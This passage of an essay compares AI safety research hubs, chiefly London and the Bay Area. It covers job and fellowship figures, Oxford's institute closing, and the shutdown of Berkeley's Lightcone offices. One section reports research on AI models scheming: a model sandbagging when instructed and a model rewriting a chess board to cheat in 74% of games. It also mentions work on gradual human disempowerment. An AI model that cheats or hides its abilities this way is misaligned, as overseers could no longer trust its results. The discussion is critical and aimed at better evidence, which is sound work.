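MATS has since grown. It reports that it had 63 participants in the winter of 2023–24. According to its analysis of the summer 2026 round, about 2,200 people applied and it made about 120 offers. The main 12-week programme now runs in London as well as Berkeley.

Britain has other programmes that don't start in California. Among alumni of nine advanced fellowships, 218 had attended MATS, 118 the fellowship run by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), 84 ERA in Cambridge, and 67 Pivotal, which now uses LISA's office. The three British programmes total 269, more than MATS, although a few people attended more than one and some took part before the programmes settled in their present cities. If these figures are roughly right, Britain trains about as many new AI safety researchers as Berkeley does, especially in policy.

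### Oxford after the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford was the obvious second centre for AI safety work when mingyuan named it her preferred alternative to Berkeley in 2020. Nick Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005, and its staff wrote some of the first academic work on the risks of advanced AI. The founders of effective altruism were nearby, and for a time the Centre for Effective Altruism shared the institute's offices.

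Oxford University closed the institute on 16 April 2024. In 2020, its parent, the Faculty of Philosophy, had stopped it from raising money or hiring staff, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute blamed administrative difficulties with the faculty. It had plenty of interested donors, and competition from Berkeley does not seem to have caused the closure.

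A university gives a new field respectability and students, but the closure showed that it can also prevent a group from spending money that donors want to give it. Berkeley's independent nonprofits don't face this risk. The institute couldn't hire for four years, while AI safety grew quickly elsewhere.

Most of its people and projects continued elsewhere. GovAI began as a programme inside the institute, became independent in 2021 and later moved to London. Owain Evans, who studied honesty in language models at the institute, now leads a research group in Berkeley. Trajan House, an office building for effective altruist organisations, remained in Oxford, as did Forethought, a small group that studies how society might cope with very rapid progress in AI. The university still has strong machine learning groups and an AI governance programme at the Oxford Martin School.

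Oxford's best-known AI safety institution closed, but the city is still among the five where most of the field's talent works. Many researchers went no farther than London, where they could keep working with colleagues they already knew. A similar closure in a more isolated city would probably have scattered them.

### Cambridge, Prague and Montreal

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge in 2012. Tallinn had become concerned about AI through Yudkowsky's essays, and he also gave money to MIRI. The local effective altruism group was at least as productive. Its members ran an online course on AI safety that grew into BlueDot Impact, and a student project on existential risk became the ERA fellowship. Cambridge has kept the fellowship and the research centre, but BlueDot moved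 to London, which now gets some of the benefit.

Prague is the clearest case of a centre that local organisers built without a large AI company. CFAR held workshops there and also trained a group of Czech instructors, as mingyuan noted in *Location Discussion Takeaways*. Jan Kulveit, one of the city's effective altruist organisers, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and then set up a research group at Charles University. In 2025 he and colleagues in several countries published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that people could gradually lose control of society as AI takes over their economic and political roles. AI safety researchers discussed it widely. But Prague still has few AI safety jobs.

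Montreal took a different route. Mila, the research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, was a leading centre of machine learning long before Bengio became one of the best-known scientists to warn about AI. In a tracker that assigned each safety paper to a single main institution, Mila ranked second with 46 papers, between MATS with 48 and Google DeepMind with 42. Yet *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* lists Montreal among the cities without a hub. The essay defines a hub as a shared office for building up the local field, which Mila evidently didn't need in order to publish. A city can apparently produce a lot of safety research and still be barely noticed by people who look for community offices and meetups.

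### Washington, Boston and New York

Washington's AI safety work is mainly about policy. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, far more than it had given MIRI by then. Helen Toner, one of the centre's first leaders, had left Melbourne with the group of organisers that Gaensbauer described. Apollo Research planned to open a Washington office in June 2026 because American officials had become much more interested in its work, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). People who advise Congress have to be near it, so the Georgetown centre is unlikely to move to California.

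Boston has had the Future of Life Institute since 2014, and student groups at Harvard and MIT have introduced many undergraduates to AI safety. Davies's career shows both what these groups can lead to and the difficulty of keeping people in Boston, since he went to London when he graduated. One commenter on *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* thought that a proper hub in Boston was "long overdue" but that Seattle should wait until it had more momentum.

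New York is at an earlier stage. *State of AI Safety 2026* (2026), an announcement for an evening of talks, describes its venue, Collider, as the city's first workspace devoted to AI safety and other projects with a social purpose. Collider is too new to have much of a record.

### How much of the field is in the Bay Area?

Nobody seems to have counted AI safety workers by city. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field grew worldwide from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, about 600 of whom did technical work. If AISI's 100 or so technical staff fit the survey's definition of technical AI safety researchers, AISI employs about a sixth of the world's total.

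That share is probably too high, because the survey mainly counts people at organisations devoted to AI safety and so misses many academics. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers in one database involved an organisation or funder from the established AI safety community. Counting academics would reduce both London's share and the Bay Area's.

A few sources do break their figures down by place:

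| | Bay Area | London | Elsewhere or remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Survey respondents, 2020 | 100 (9%) | 80 (7%) | 983 (85%) |
| AI safety and policy jobs on one board, about 2023 | 61 (54%) | 16 (14%) | 35 (31%) |
| MATS extension, 2024 | 4 (11%) | 16 (45%) | 16 (45%) |

The job figures come from a comment on *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, a question from a job seeker who didn't want to move to either city. The commenter counted the vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board on a single day. These figures are the most relevant to the Bay Area's share because they cover paid work across the field. London had about as many effective altruists as the Bay Area in 2020, but about three years later it had only about a quarter as many of these jobs. Many Londoners who cared about AI risk evidently had no local employer to apply to.

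AISI was just starting then. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers the same board from March 2023 to March 2026 and finds 215 postings from AISI and 253 from Anthropic. So a London employer that didn't exist at the start of 2023 placed 85% as many advertisements as one of San Francisco's largest AI companies. The comparison overstates AISI's hiring relative to Anthropic's, because companies fill some jobs without advertising them and one advertisement can lead to several hires. Anthropic also recruits for its London office.

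The analysis doesn't give totals by city, so it is impossible to say whether the Bay Area's share of jobs has fallen. The best available estimate is that the Bay Area had about half the field's advertised jobs in 2023. London has many more jobs than it did then, but OpenAI and Anthropic have also expanded greatly in San Francisco. The Bay Area may well have a similar share of a much larger total today.

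### Why London grew

Government money is the most obvious explanation for London's growth, but a public institute doesn't seem to be enough to create a hub. AISI's annual budget is many times what Open Philanthropy has given LISA, and it doesn't depend on a few donors in California. The New York Times lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as countries with their own institutes, yet only Canada and Singapore have a city among the ten in *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*. The essay may overlook work in China or Japan, and most of these institutes are probably much smaller than Britain's.

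Britain could build a large institute quickly because experienced people already lived there or were willing to come. Irving had led teams at OpenAI and then DeepMind. AISI's research director, Chris Summerfield, had worked at DeepMind and Oxford. A government setting up the same institute in a city without an AI company or a strong university would have had to persuade nearly all the senior staff to move.

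An AI company alone isn't enough to create an AI safety hub. Seattle has Microsoft and Amazon but no such hub. DeepMind differed because one of its founders cared about safety from the beginning and the company employed people to work on it. Those employees could later advise the government, mentor newcomers and speak at LISA.

Local groups explain the smaller organisations best. Effective altruists were involved in LISA, BlueDot and the British fellowships, and LISA opened two months before Sunak announced AISI. The rationalist meetup in a London pub has had much less visible influence. Its members may have gone on to work in AI safety, but none of the main London organisations seems to have grown out of it. Researchers in London have done a great deal of AI safety work without the dense rationalist community that several people in the 2020 debate assumed it needed.

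I think DeepMind is responsible for most of London's lead over other European cities, and the government for most of the growth since 2023. Without the local groups, London would probably still have DeepMind and AISI, but far fewer places for a beginner to start. Prague and Cambridge suggest that such groups can train people and support a good research team without a large local employer, but that many of the people they train have to find work elsewhere.

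### Do people trained elsewhere still leave for California?

Many AI safety researchers who train outside the Bay Area expect to move there. Sixteen researchers, most of them from the London office, answered a survey at the end of the 2024 MATS extension. Between 30% and 50% of the responses mentioned worries about visas or location, including the shortage of jobs outside the Bay Area. The survey doesn't show how many researchers moved there. When MATS followed up about five months after the programme, 18 people replied. Six were doing independent research, four were on PhD programmes and three had no job. Hardly any had joined the AI companies that most had hoped to work for, so the main obstacle in 2024 was a lack of jobs anywhere.

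Some well-known researchers have left Britain for the Bay Area. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021, and Evans went from Oxford to Berkeley. Others have gone the opposite way. Neel Nanda worked at Anthropic in San Francisco before he joined DeepMind in London, and Leung left OpenAI for the British government. These are prominent people whose moves are easy to trace, so their cases don't show which direction is more common overall.

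Pay is better in California. Apart from its senior leaders, AISI's staff can earn at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies to work there. Apollo Research has offered between £100,000 and £200,000, according to its *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* job listing. People who accept these salaries presumably believe in the work or want to live in London. But some describe government service as a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave after a few years.

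The best evidence that San Francisco still has an advantage is that London organisations have also opened offices there. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing our San Francisco office* gives the reasons as hiring more talented people, working with the American institute and getting closer to the wider research community. Apollo Research had three people in San Francisco in May 2026 and wanted at least ten by the end of the year. It says it lets staff transfer between offices and now advertises every job in both cities.

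If Apollo reaches ten people in San Francisco and keeps its 35 in Europe, 22% of its staff will be in California, and it will still be a London organisation with a branch. If the London office shrinks while the San Francisco office grows, Apollo's London office will have lost people to the Bay Area as New York's rationalist community did, but through transfers arranged by their employer. If both offices grow, the San Francisco office will mostly have let Apollo hire people who would never have moved to Britain.

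People also travel from Berkeley to London for shorter visits. In March 2026 the Berkeley research group FAR.AI organised the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), which drew more than 200 researchers, officials and others. Regular meetings like this let people in London hear about new work without living in California.

MATS could do more than anyone to measure how many people leave other communities for the Bay Area. By late 2025, more than 200 of its alumni worked at AI safety organisations and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, AISI and Apollo. All five have staff in both London and the Bay Area, so the employer's name doesn't show where a person lives. A list of where each person lived before MATS, where they trained and where they live now would show whether people who train in London stay there.

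London's AI safety work can survive departures that would ruin a meetup, because AISI has a salary to offer a departing researcher's replacement and can recruit from almost any country, including the United States. A meetup whose volunteer organiser moves to Berkeley has to hope that someone else will do the work unpaid.

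## Did concentration improve or harm AI safety's judgement?

AI safety researchers can be productive and still work on the wrong problems, trust the wrong people or help the wrong companies. People who live close together hear more objections to their plans, which should help them notice mistakes, but they may also hear the same opinions from everyone they know. In 2023 the organisers of a large shared office in Berkeley closed it partly because they had come to doubt the community it served. Their published reasons are the most detailed evidence on this question.

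### Spreading mistakes and catching them

During the 2020 debate about leaving Berkeley, one commenter worried that a harmful idea or a bad social norm could take over a single hub. The commenter also thought local politics affected people's thinking, and that Bay Area rationalists sometimes overcompensated for the irrationality around them. A single hub would also be an easier target for anyone wanting to attack the community.

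A simple case shows the cost of a shared mistake. Suppose five research groups each choose an approach that has a 20% chance of proving useful:

- five unrelated approaches: 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance that at least one is useful
- one approach shared by all five: 20% chance

On average, one group in five does useful work, whether the groups take separate approaches or share one. But when all five share an approach, there is an 80% chance that none of them does useful work. To make up for this, talking to one another would have to make the shared approach more than three times as likely to succeed. Real groups fall between these two cases, since neighbours rarely agree about everything.

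Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* (2025) argues that insularity has already done the field some harm. Researchers in the Bay Area and London often live with, date and work beside one another, and the article warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in this research "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. University researchers complained that newcomers kept reinventing existing methods.

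If the enthusiasm was a mistake, being far from Berkeley did little to prevent it. Academics elsewhere took up the subject because students wanted advisers and funders wanted people to fund. Google DeepMind, in London, also took it up, but was cutting back some of this work when the article appeared. As a company with its own budget, it could change direction without first persuading grant-makers.

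The same article gives the case for a close network. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his team, found it much easier to take on someone he already knew. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. People who can message one another get criticism the same day, though probably from people who share their assumptions.

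LessWrong has some claim to good collective judgement. In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure pointed out that the forum's users had taken an early interest in deep learning, the pandemic and the failure of many psychology experiments to replicate. A fundraising appeal naturally lists successes, and a fair test would also count false alarms. But readers anywhere could join these discussions, so the successes are stronger evidence of good judgement on the forum than in Berkeley.

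### What the Lightcone offices did

Lightcone opened the offices in August 2021 for people working on existential risk, effective altruism and rationalist projects. It rented space from WeWork, which let it open within three weeks and find out whether anyone wanted an office. According to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, which Lightcone's staff published in March 2023, some 500 to 600 people used the space, including guests at parties, and roughly 100 had more or less permanent access. FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices there, and trainees from MATS worked there for about ten weeks at a time.

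Lightcone provided free food as well as desks:

- rent, food and contractors: ($70,000 + $35,000 + $5,000) × 12 = $1.32 million a year
- staff time: about $75,000 a year

The total of about $1.4 million comes to roughly $14,000 a year for each regular user. Lightcone thought it had paid about 50% too much rent because it had kept putting off signing a long lease.

Beginners seem to have benefited most. In the replies to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, a former MATS trainee guessed that they had learned more than three times as fast by talking to other researchers there. This fits the findings from the online retailer, where new engineers gained most from sitting near their teams.

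But the office apparently started few collaborations. Ben Pace, who ran it with Oliver Habryka, thought that hardly any new projects had come out of it except between people who had long known each other. He also thought that most users had not invested much in one another, apart from a few who gave mathematics talks or worked closely in small teams. This is one organiser's impression, but it counts against the theory of chance meetings. The office brought together and fed about 100 people with similar aims, so if the theory were right, he should have seen more new partnerships.

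### Why the organisers closed them

On 26 January 2023 Pace told users the offices would close on 24 March. Habryka explained that he had considered them valuable only if the existing community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had doubted this before FTX collapsed in November 2022, and doubted it much more afterwards. He was not sure the community did more harm than good, but thought the chance was high enough that he couldn't justify helping it grow so indiscriminately.

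He listed many reasons, most of which he had written down in October 2022. Several concerned how living in Berkeley affected people's thinking. Many researchers had told him that they found it hard to think clearly there, and that they had better ideas after leaving or keeping their distance from the core of the community. He didn't know whether their work supported this.

When a reader asked what might cause the problem, Habryka blamed a status hierarchy with high stakes and unclear rules. He felt strong pressure to hold certain views so that people would think he had good judgement, and thought the pressure had grown since FTX's collapse made money scarcer. He had also given in to pressure to keep interesting but socially awkward people out of the office, which he called "probably a terrible mistake". Influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts or threaten their authors,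 for example over a claim that OpenAI did not take alignment seriously. None of them had first posted a reply arguing that the author was wrong.

Pace's account of admissions shows how the people running a shared office can repeat others' mistakes. He admitted some people because Lightcone respected their work, and others because they were in good standing with effective altruists, for example because they had major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. Over the past year, he had come to rely mostly on the second reason. So when funders backed the wrong person, Lightcone was likely to offer that person a desk and respected colleagues. One organiser later thought Lightcone would probably have invited Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, if the office had existed five years earlier and he had asked.

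Habryka and Pace were writing soon after a scandal. They had spent years building the community they described, and neither had measured its effect on anyone's work. Habryka suspected he was partly just unhappy that his surroundings had become more professional. Their accounts of their own decisions are stronger evidence, because they had little to gain by admitting that they had excluded people for being awkward or let in people they did not respect.

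The closure is also some evidence that a close community can correct itself. Two insiders decided that a popular project might be harmful, interviewed 16 of its users and shut it within two months of announcing the decision. But outsiders learned the reasons late. Habryka's list appeared in the office's internal chat in January and on LessWrong only in March, after a colleague prompted him and Pace to publish. He also criticised a prominent effective altruist in another discussion of the closure, *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, and said that others held similar opinions but seemed never to have told the wider movement. Insiders who talk often can warn each other about a person or a project while donors and newcomers elsewhere hear nothing.

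### The replies

One reader pointed out that Lightcone could have kept the office and been stricter about who used it. Pace answered that he had been trying to support effective altruists as a community and could not decide on his own who belonged to it. For instance, he had made a point of welcoming the first effective altruist from a particular country, even if the person's work did not excite him. Someone who had used the office since its early days suggested that a future one should choose people who wanted to understand how agents work over people who wanted to reduce existential risk. Another reader objected that this would lock in one approach to research. Strict admission keeps out careerists, but it also makes everyone inside more likely to make the same mistake.

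The longest argument was over Habryka's claim that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers mainly wanted to make their field look legitimate. One reader put the share at 10% to 20%. Habryka replied that he would put all of DeepMind's safety work in that category, though he thought its staff meant well. Rohin Shah of DeepMind agreed that the description fit a good part of his own work, which he defended, but he listed many research projects that it did not fit. Another participant thought they were confusing honestly explaining a danger to sceptical colleagues with polishing the field's reputation.

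The exchange was useful because Habryka had based his claim partly on private conversations with Shah, and he learned only by publishing it that he might have misunderstood them. The exchange took place in writing between people at organisations in different countries.

Another commenter said that within weeks the organisations in the office had raised money for a new office from the same group of donors that funded Lightcone. If so, the closure changed Lightcone's relationship with the community but did little to disperse its members.

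### Lighthaven

Lightcone had bought the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel, with a loan of about $16.5 million from Jaan Tallinn. It had planned to move the offices there, but instead renovated the building and opened it as Lighthaven. Pace had written in January 2023 that he would prefer something like a continuous festival, with events for different audiences and perhaps a small office for independent researchers. Lighthaven is close to that.

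A reader later asked why Lightcone had closed one gathering place because it might be harmful, then made another a priority. A Lightcone staff member answered that only 10 to 20 people worked at Lighthaven permanently, and that its big events drew people from neighbouring communities. The staff member added that Lightcone charged for most things, which made relations with its guests "a lot less weird and sycophantic". People who pay have less reason to flatter their host than people given free desks. *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* had promised prices between Lightcone's own costs and the value of the space to the client.

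In 2025 more than 600 people came to LessOnline, Lightcone's yearly festival for bloggers. That November, 41 writers paid to stay at the venue and publish something every day. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts that appeared on LessWrong that month, and their posts averaged 50 points from readers, compared with 28 for the rest. The month together produced popular writing, but the scores aren't proof that it was more accurate, because the voters belong to the same community as the writers.

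People who mainly want to meet others and exchange ideas can visit Lighthaven instead of moving to Berkeley. The Boston organiser who wrote *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?* works at many of its events and goes home to friends in Boston. Visitors can also disagree with people in Berkeley without upsetting their housemates or putting a job at risk, so they should feel less of the pressure that Habryka described. But a weekend's visit is too short to learn which quietly respected people others have stopped trusting.

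Rationalists who visit Berkeley instead of living there still depend on one place. Lighthaven, the most important meeting place for rationalists from many cities, earned $3.2 million in 2025 and spent $3.6 million, including $1 million in mortgage interest. Lightcone Infrastructure expected to close and begin selling the venue if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026. The donation page for its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* later showed $1,457,155, just over that threshold. Gifts made in other ways may have provided a larger margin, but the venue was in some danger of closing.

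FTX's collapse also hurt Lightcone financially. The FTX Future Fund had been one of its main donors in 2022, and Lightcone later reached a settlement with FTX's bankruptcy estate. Tallinn and an associated fund provided $1.7 million for the settlement, partly as an advance against his future donations, which he halved until the reductions totalled $1.29 million. This harm came through a shared donor, so Lightcone would have suffered it in Boston or Oxford too.

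Offices like the one Lightcone closed still have supporters. Mox, which describes itself as San Francisco's largest AI safety coworking space, asked donors for $450,000 for 2026 about a year after it opened. It wants to bring together many people and projects it admires without committing to a single theory of AI safety. Avoiding a single theory is a sensible precaution against a shared mistake, but it may not help much if all the projects depend on the same few donors.

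### Living near the AI companies

Safety researchers near AI companies can get jobs there, hear results early and talk to the people who make decisions. Some cannot study a company's best models without its help. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that academics without such access can feel their work is less relevant. Some company employees, however, reported having little more access than academics.

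Lightcone considers its influence on AI companies an achievement. It wrote that LessWrong's ideas had clearly and heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI). In January 2023 Habryka had called much the same influence a likely source of harm. He thought ideas from AI safety, effective altruism and rationalism had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and said he would feel better about a world without any of the three. He also suspected that warnings about powerful AI had made more people eager to build it.

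The two assessments are compatible. A leader who has read LessWrong may take more precautions than a rival who hasn't, and may also have started a company because of what he read there. How much harm this did depends on how soon others would have built similar systems. One commenter thought the community had brought powerful AI forward by about five years. Habryka thought this plausible enough to worry about. But he put the chance of a speed-up of more than ten years at about 3%, because computing was becoming cheaper and somebody would have tried the same methods. Another reader, who had become much more optimistic about controlling AI, thought Habryka and Pace had probably done a great deal of good.

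People still disagree about which parts of the community were responsible. In the comments on *What just happened?*, a retrospective on AI alignment, one reader thought that MIRI's research had not made matters significantly worse but that Open Philanthropy's funding of OpenAI had. If that is right, Open Philanthropy did more damage than MIRI, a research group in Berkeley, and could have made the grant from any city.

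The companies' history also makes it hard to blame the Berkeley gathering. DeepMind's London founders needed only a short conference visit to find an early investor. Living nearby probably mattered more for later recruitment, since a hub makes it easier to change jobs, whether or not the new job is good for the world. Nobody seems to have counted how many people moved from safety groups into work that made AI more powerful, or asked whether they would have done so without the hub.

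Habryka's experience suggests that closeness may do little to help people judge the companies' leaders. He wrote that Anthropic's plan relied on trusting its leadership, and that he could judge their moral character only slightly better than he could have judged that of FTX's leaders. He had spent years near the centre of the same community and was far better connected than most people in it.

Friendships and jobs can also discourage criticism. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled conflicts of interest in good faith, but a researcher may still hesitate to criticize a partner's employer. Researchers who join a company lose some freedom to publish. A former OpenAI researcher said claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar there than claims about its downsides. One critic thinks Lighthaven should not rent space to people who are building dangerous AI.

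### Priorities in London and the Bay Area

If the Bay Area has its own blind spots, London's researchers should make different choices, and in some ways they do. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, criticised studies claiming that AI systems already show signs of scheming. It compared these studies with experiments of the 1960s and 1970s in which researchers believed that apes had learned sign language. Excitement about the ape research ended after the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically recorded his chimp's lessons and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

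The critics objected that many studies of scheming relied on striking examples and lacked proper controls. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This could not distinguish a model that hides its abilities from one that follows instructions. In another, a model tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games. The critics accepted that this was cheating, but the study's definition of cheating also covered surprising moves that might just have been bad. As far as they could tell, none of the main papers had been formally peer reviewed.

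Summerfield and colleagues took the risk seriously and wanted better evidence about it. They attributed part of the problem to a small, overlapping set of authors from a "tight-knit community" who had written most of the papers. But that community extended beyond California. Apollo Research, whose work they also discussed, had its main office in London, as the institute did. Apollo had warned readers that one of its notes was less rigorous than its published papers, and its head defended fast publication. The two London organisations therefore disagreed about how much evidence was enough, and differences in employer and training explain this better than location does.

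DeepMind's choices in 2023 looked much more like Berkeley's. Shah's list included mechanistic interpretability, ways to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors at a task, and methods for eliciting a model's knowledge. The last was a favourite problem of the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, and members of DeepMind's team had entered a prize competition on it. These few cases can't represent every organisation in either region, but they suggest that researchers in London and Berkeley can share priorities by reading the same papers, and that researchers in the same city can have different priorities.

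### How to separate place from money and reading

Much of what looks like Berkeley's influence may have reached people through websites and donors. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes four routes by which the field's ideas spread: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. None of these requires people to live in the same city.

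A 2023 survey by Open Philanthropy points the same way. It asked about 350 people, many of them in AI safety, what had mattered most to their careers, and Lightcone published some of the rounded totals:

| Influence | Times named among a person's top four |
|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 125 |
| University groups | 90 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 |
| Open Philanthropy | 60 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 45 |
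| Other writing on LessWrong | 40 |
| Lightcone's other projects | 15 |

In Open Philanthropy's survey of how people entered the field, 80,000 Hours, by then back in Britain, ranked far above Lightcone's offices and events. But somebody who entered by reading may still have formed most of their opinions at parties in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy also invited mostly people whose work it thought promising, so the answers can't show how people outside its circle would have judged the field.

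A better study could begin with the map of co-authors in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which covers 4,564 people who had written at least two papers on AI safety or ethics. Researchers could add each person's city, main funder and dated predictions, wait until events had settled the predictions, and then check which pairs of people had made the same mistakes. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

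| Share of mistakes in common | Same funder | Different funders |
|---|---|---|
| Same city | 60% | 45% |
| Different cities | 55% | 40% |

Here a shared funder adds 15 percentage points and a shared city adds 5. A similar comparison could use the websites people read. The study would also have to follow people before and after they moved, since those who choose Berkeley may already agree with its residents.

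Two past events could serve as rough tests of whether location or funding affected people's opinions more. When the Lightcone offices closed, the tenants had to work elsewhere but kept most of their funders, although many of them seem to have moved together. When Good Ventures stopped funding work like Lightcone's, Lightcone lost a major source of money but stayed in Berkeley. Comparing what the people involved wrote before and after each event would give some idea of the answer.

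Interviews would help reveal opinions that people keep to themselves. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked experts what big mistakes the community had made, and told them not to defer to others. Researchers could ask the same question in Berkeley, London and a city with few AI safety jobs, and promise anonymity. The answers would show whether people near the centre hold fewer unusual views or are only more reluctant to express them.

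The field could also reduce the danger without waiting for an answer. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code under which researchers would publish their materials and disclose attempts to break their own results, so that outsiders could challenge them. This would have helped Summerfield and colleagues check the studies of scheming, but it would have less effect on what researchers choose to study. If five groups follow the same unpromising idea and document their work perfectly, outsiders will see more easily what went wrong, but the groups will still have spent years on it.
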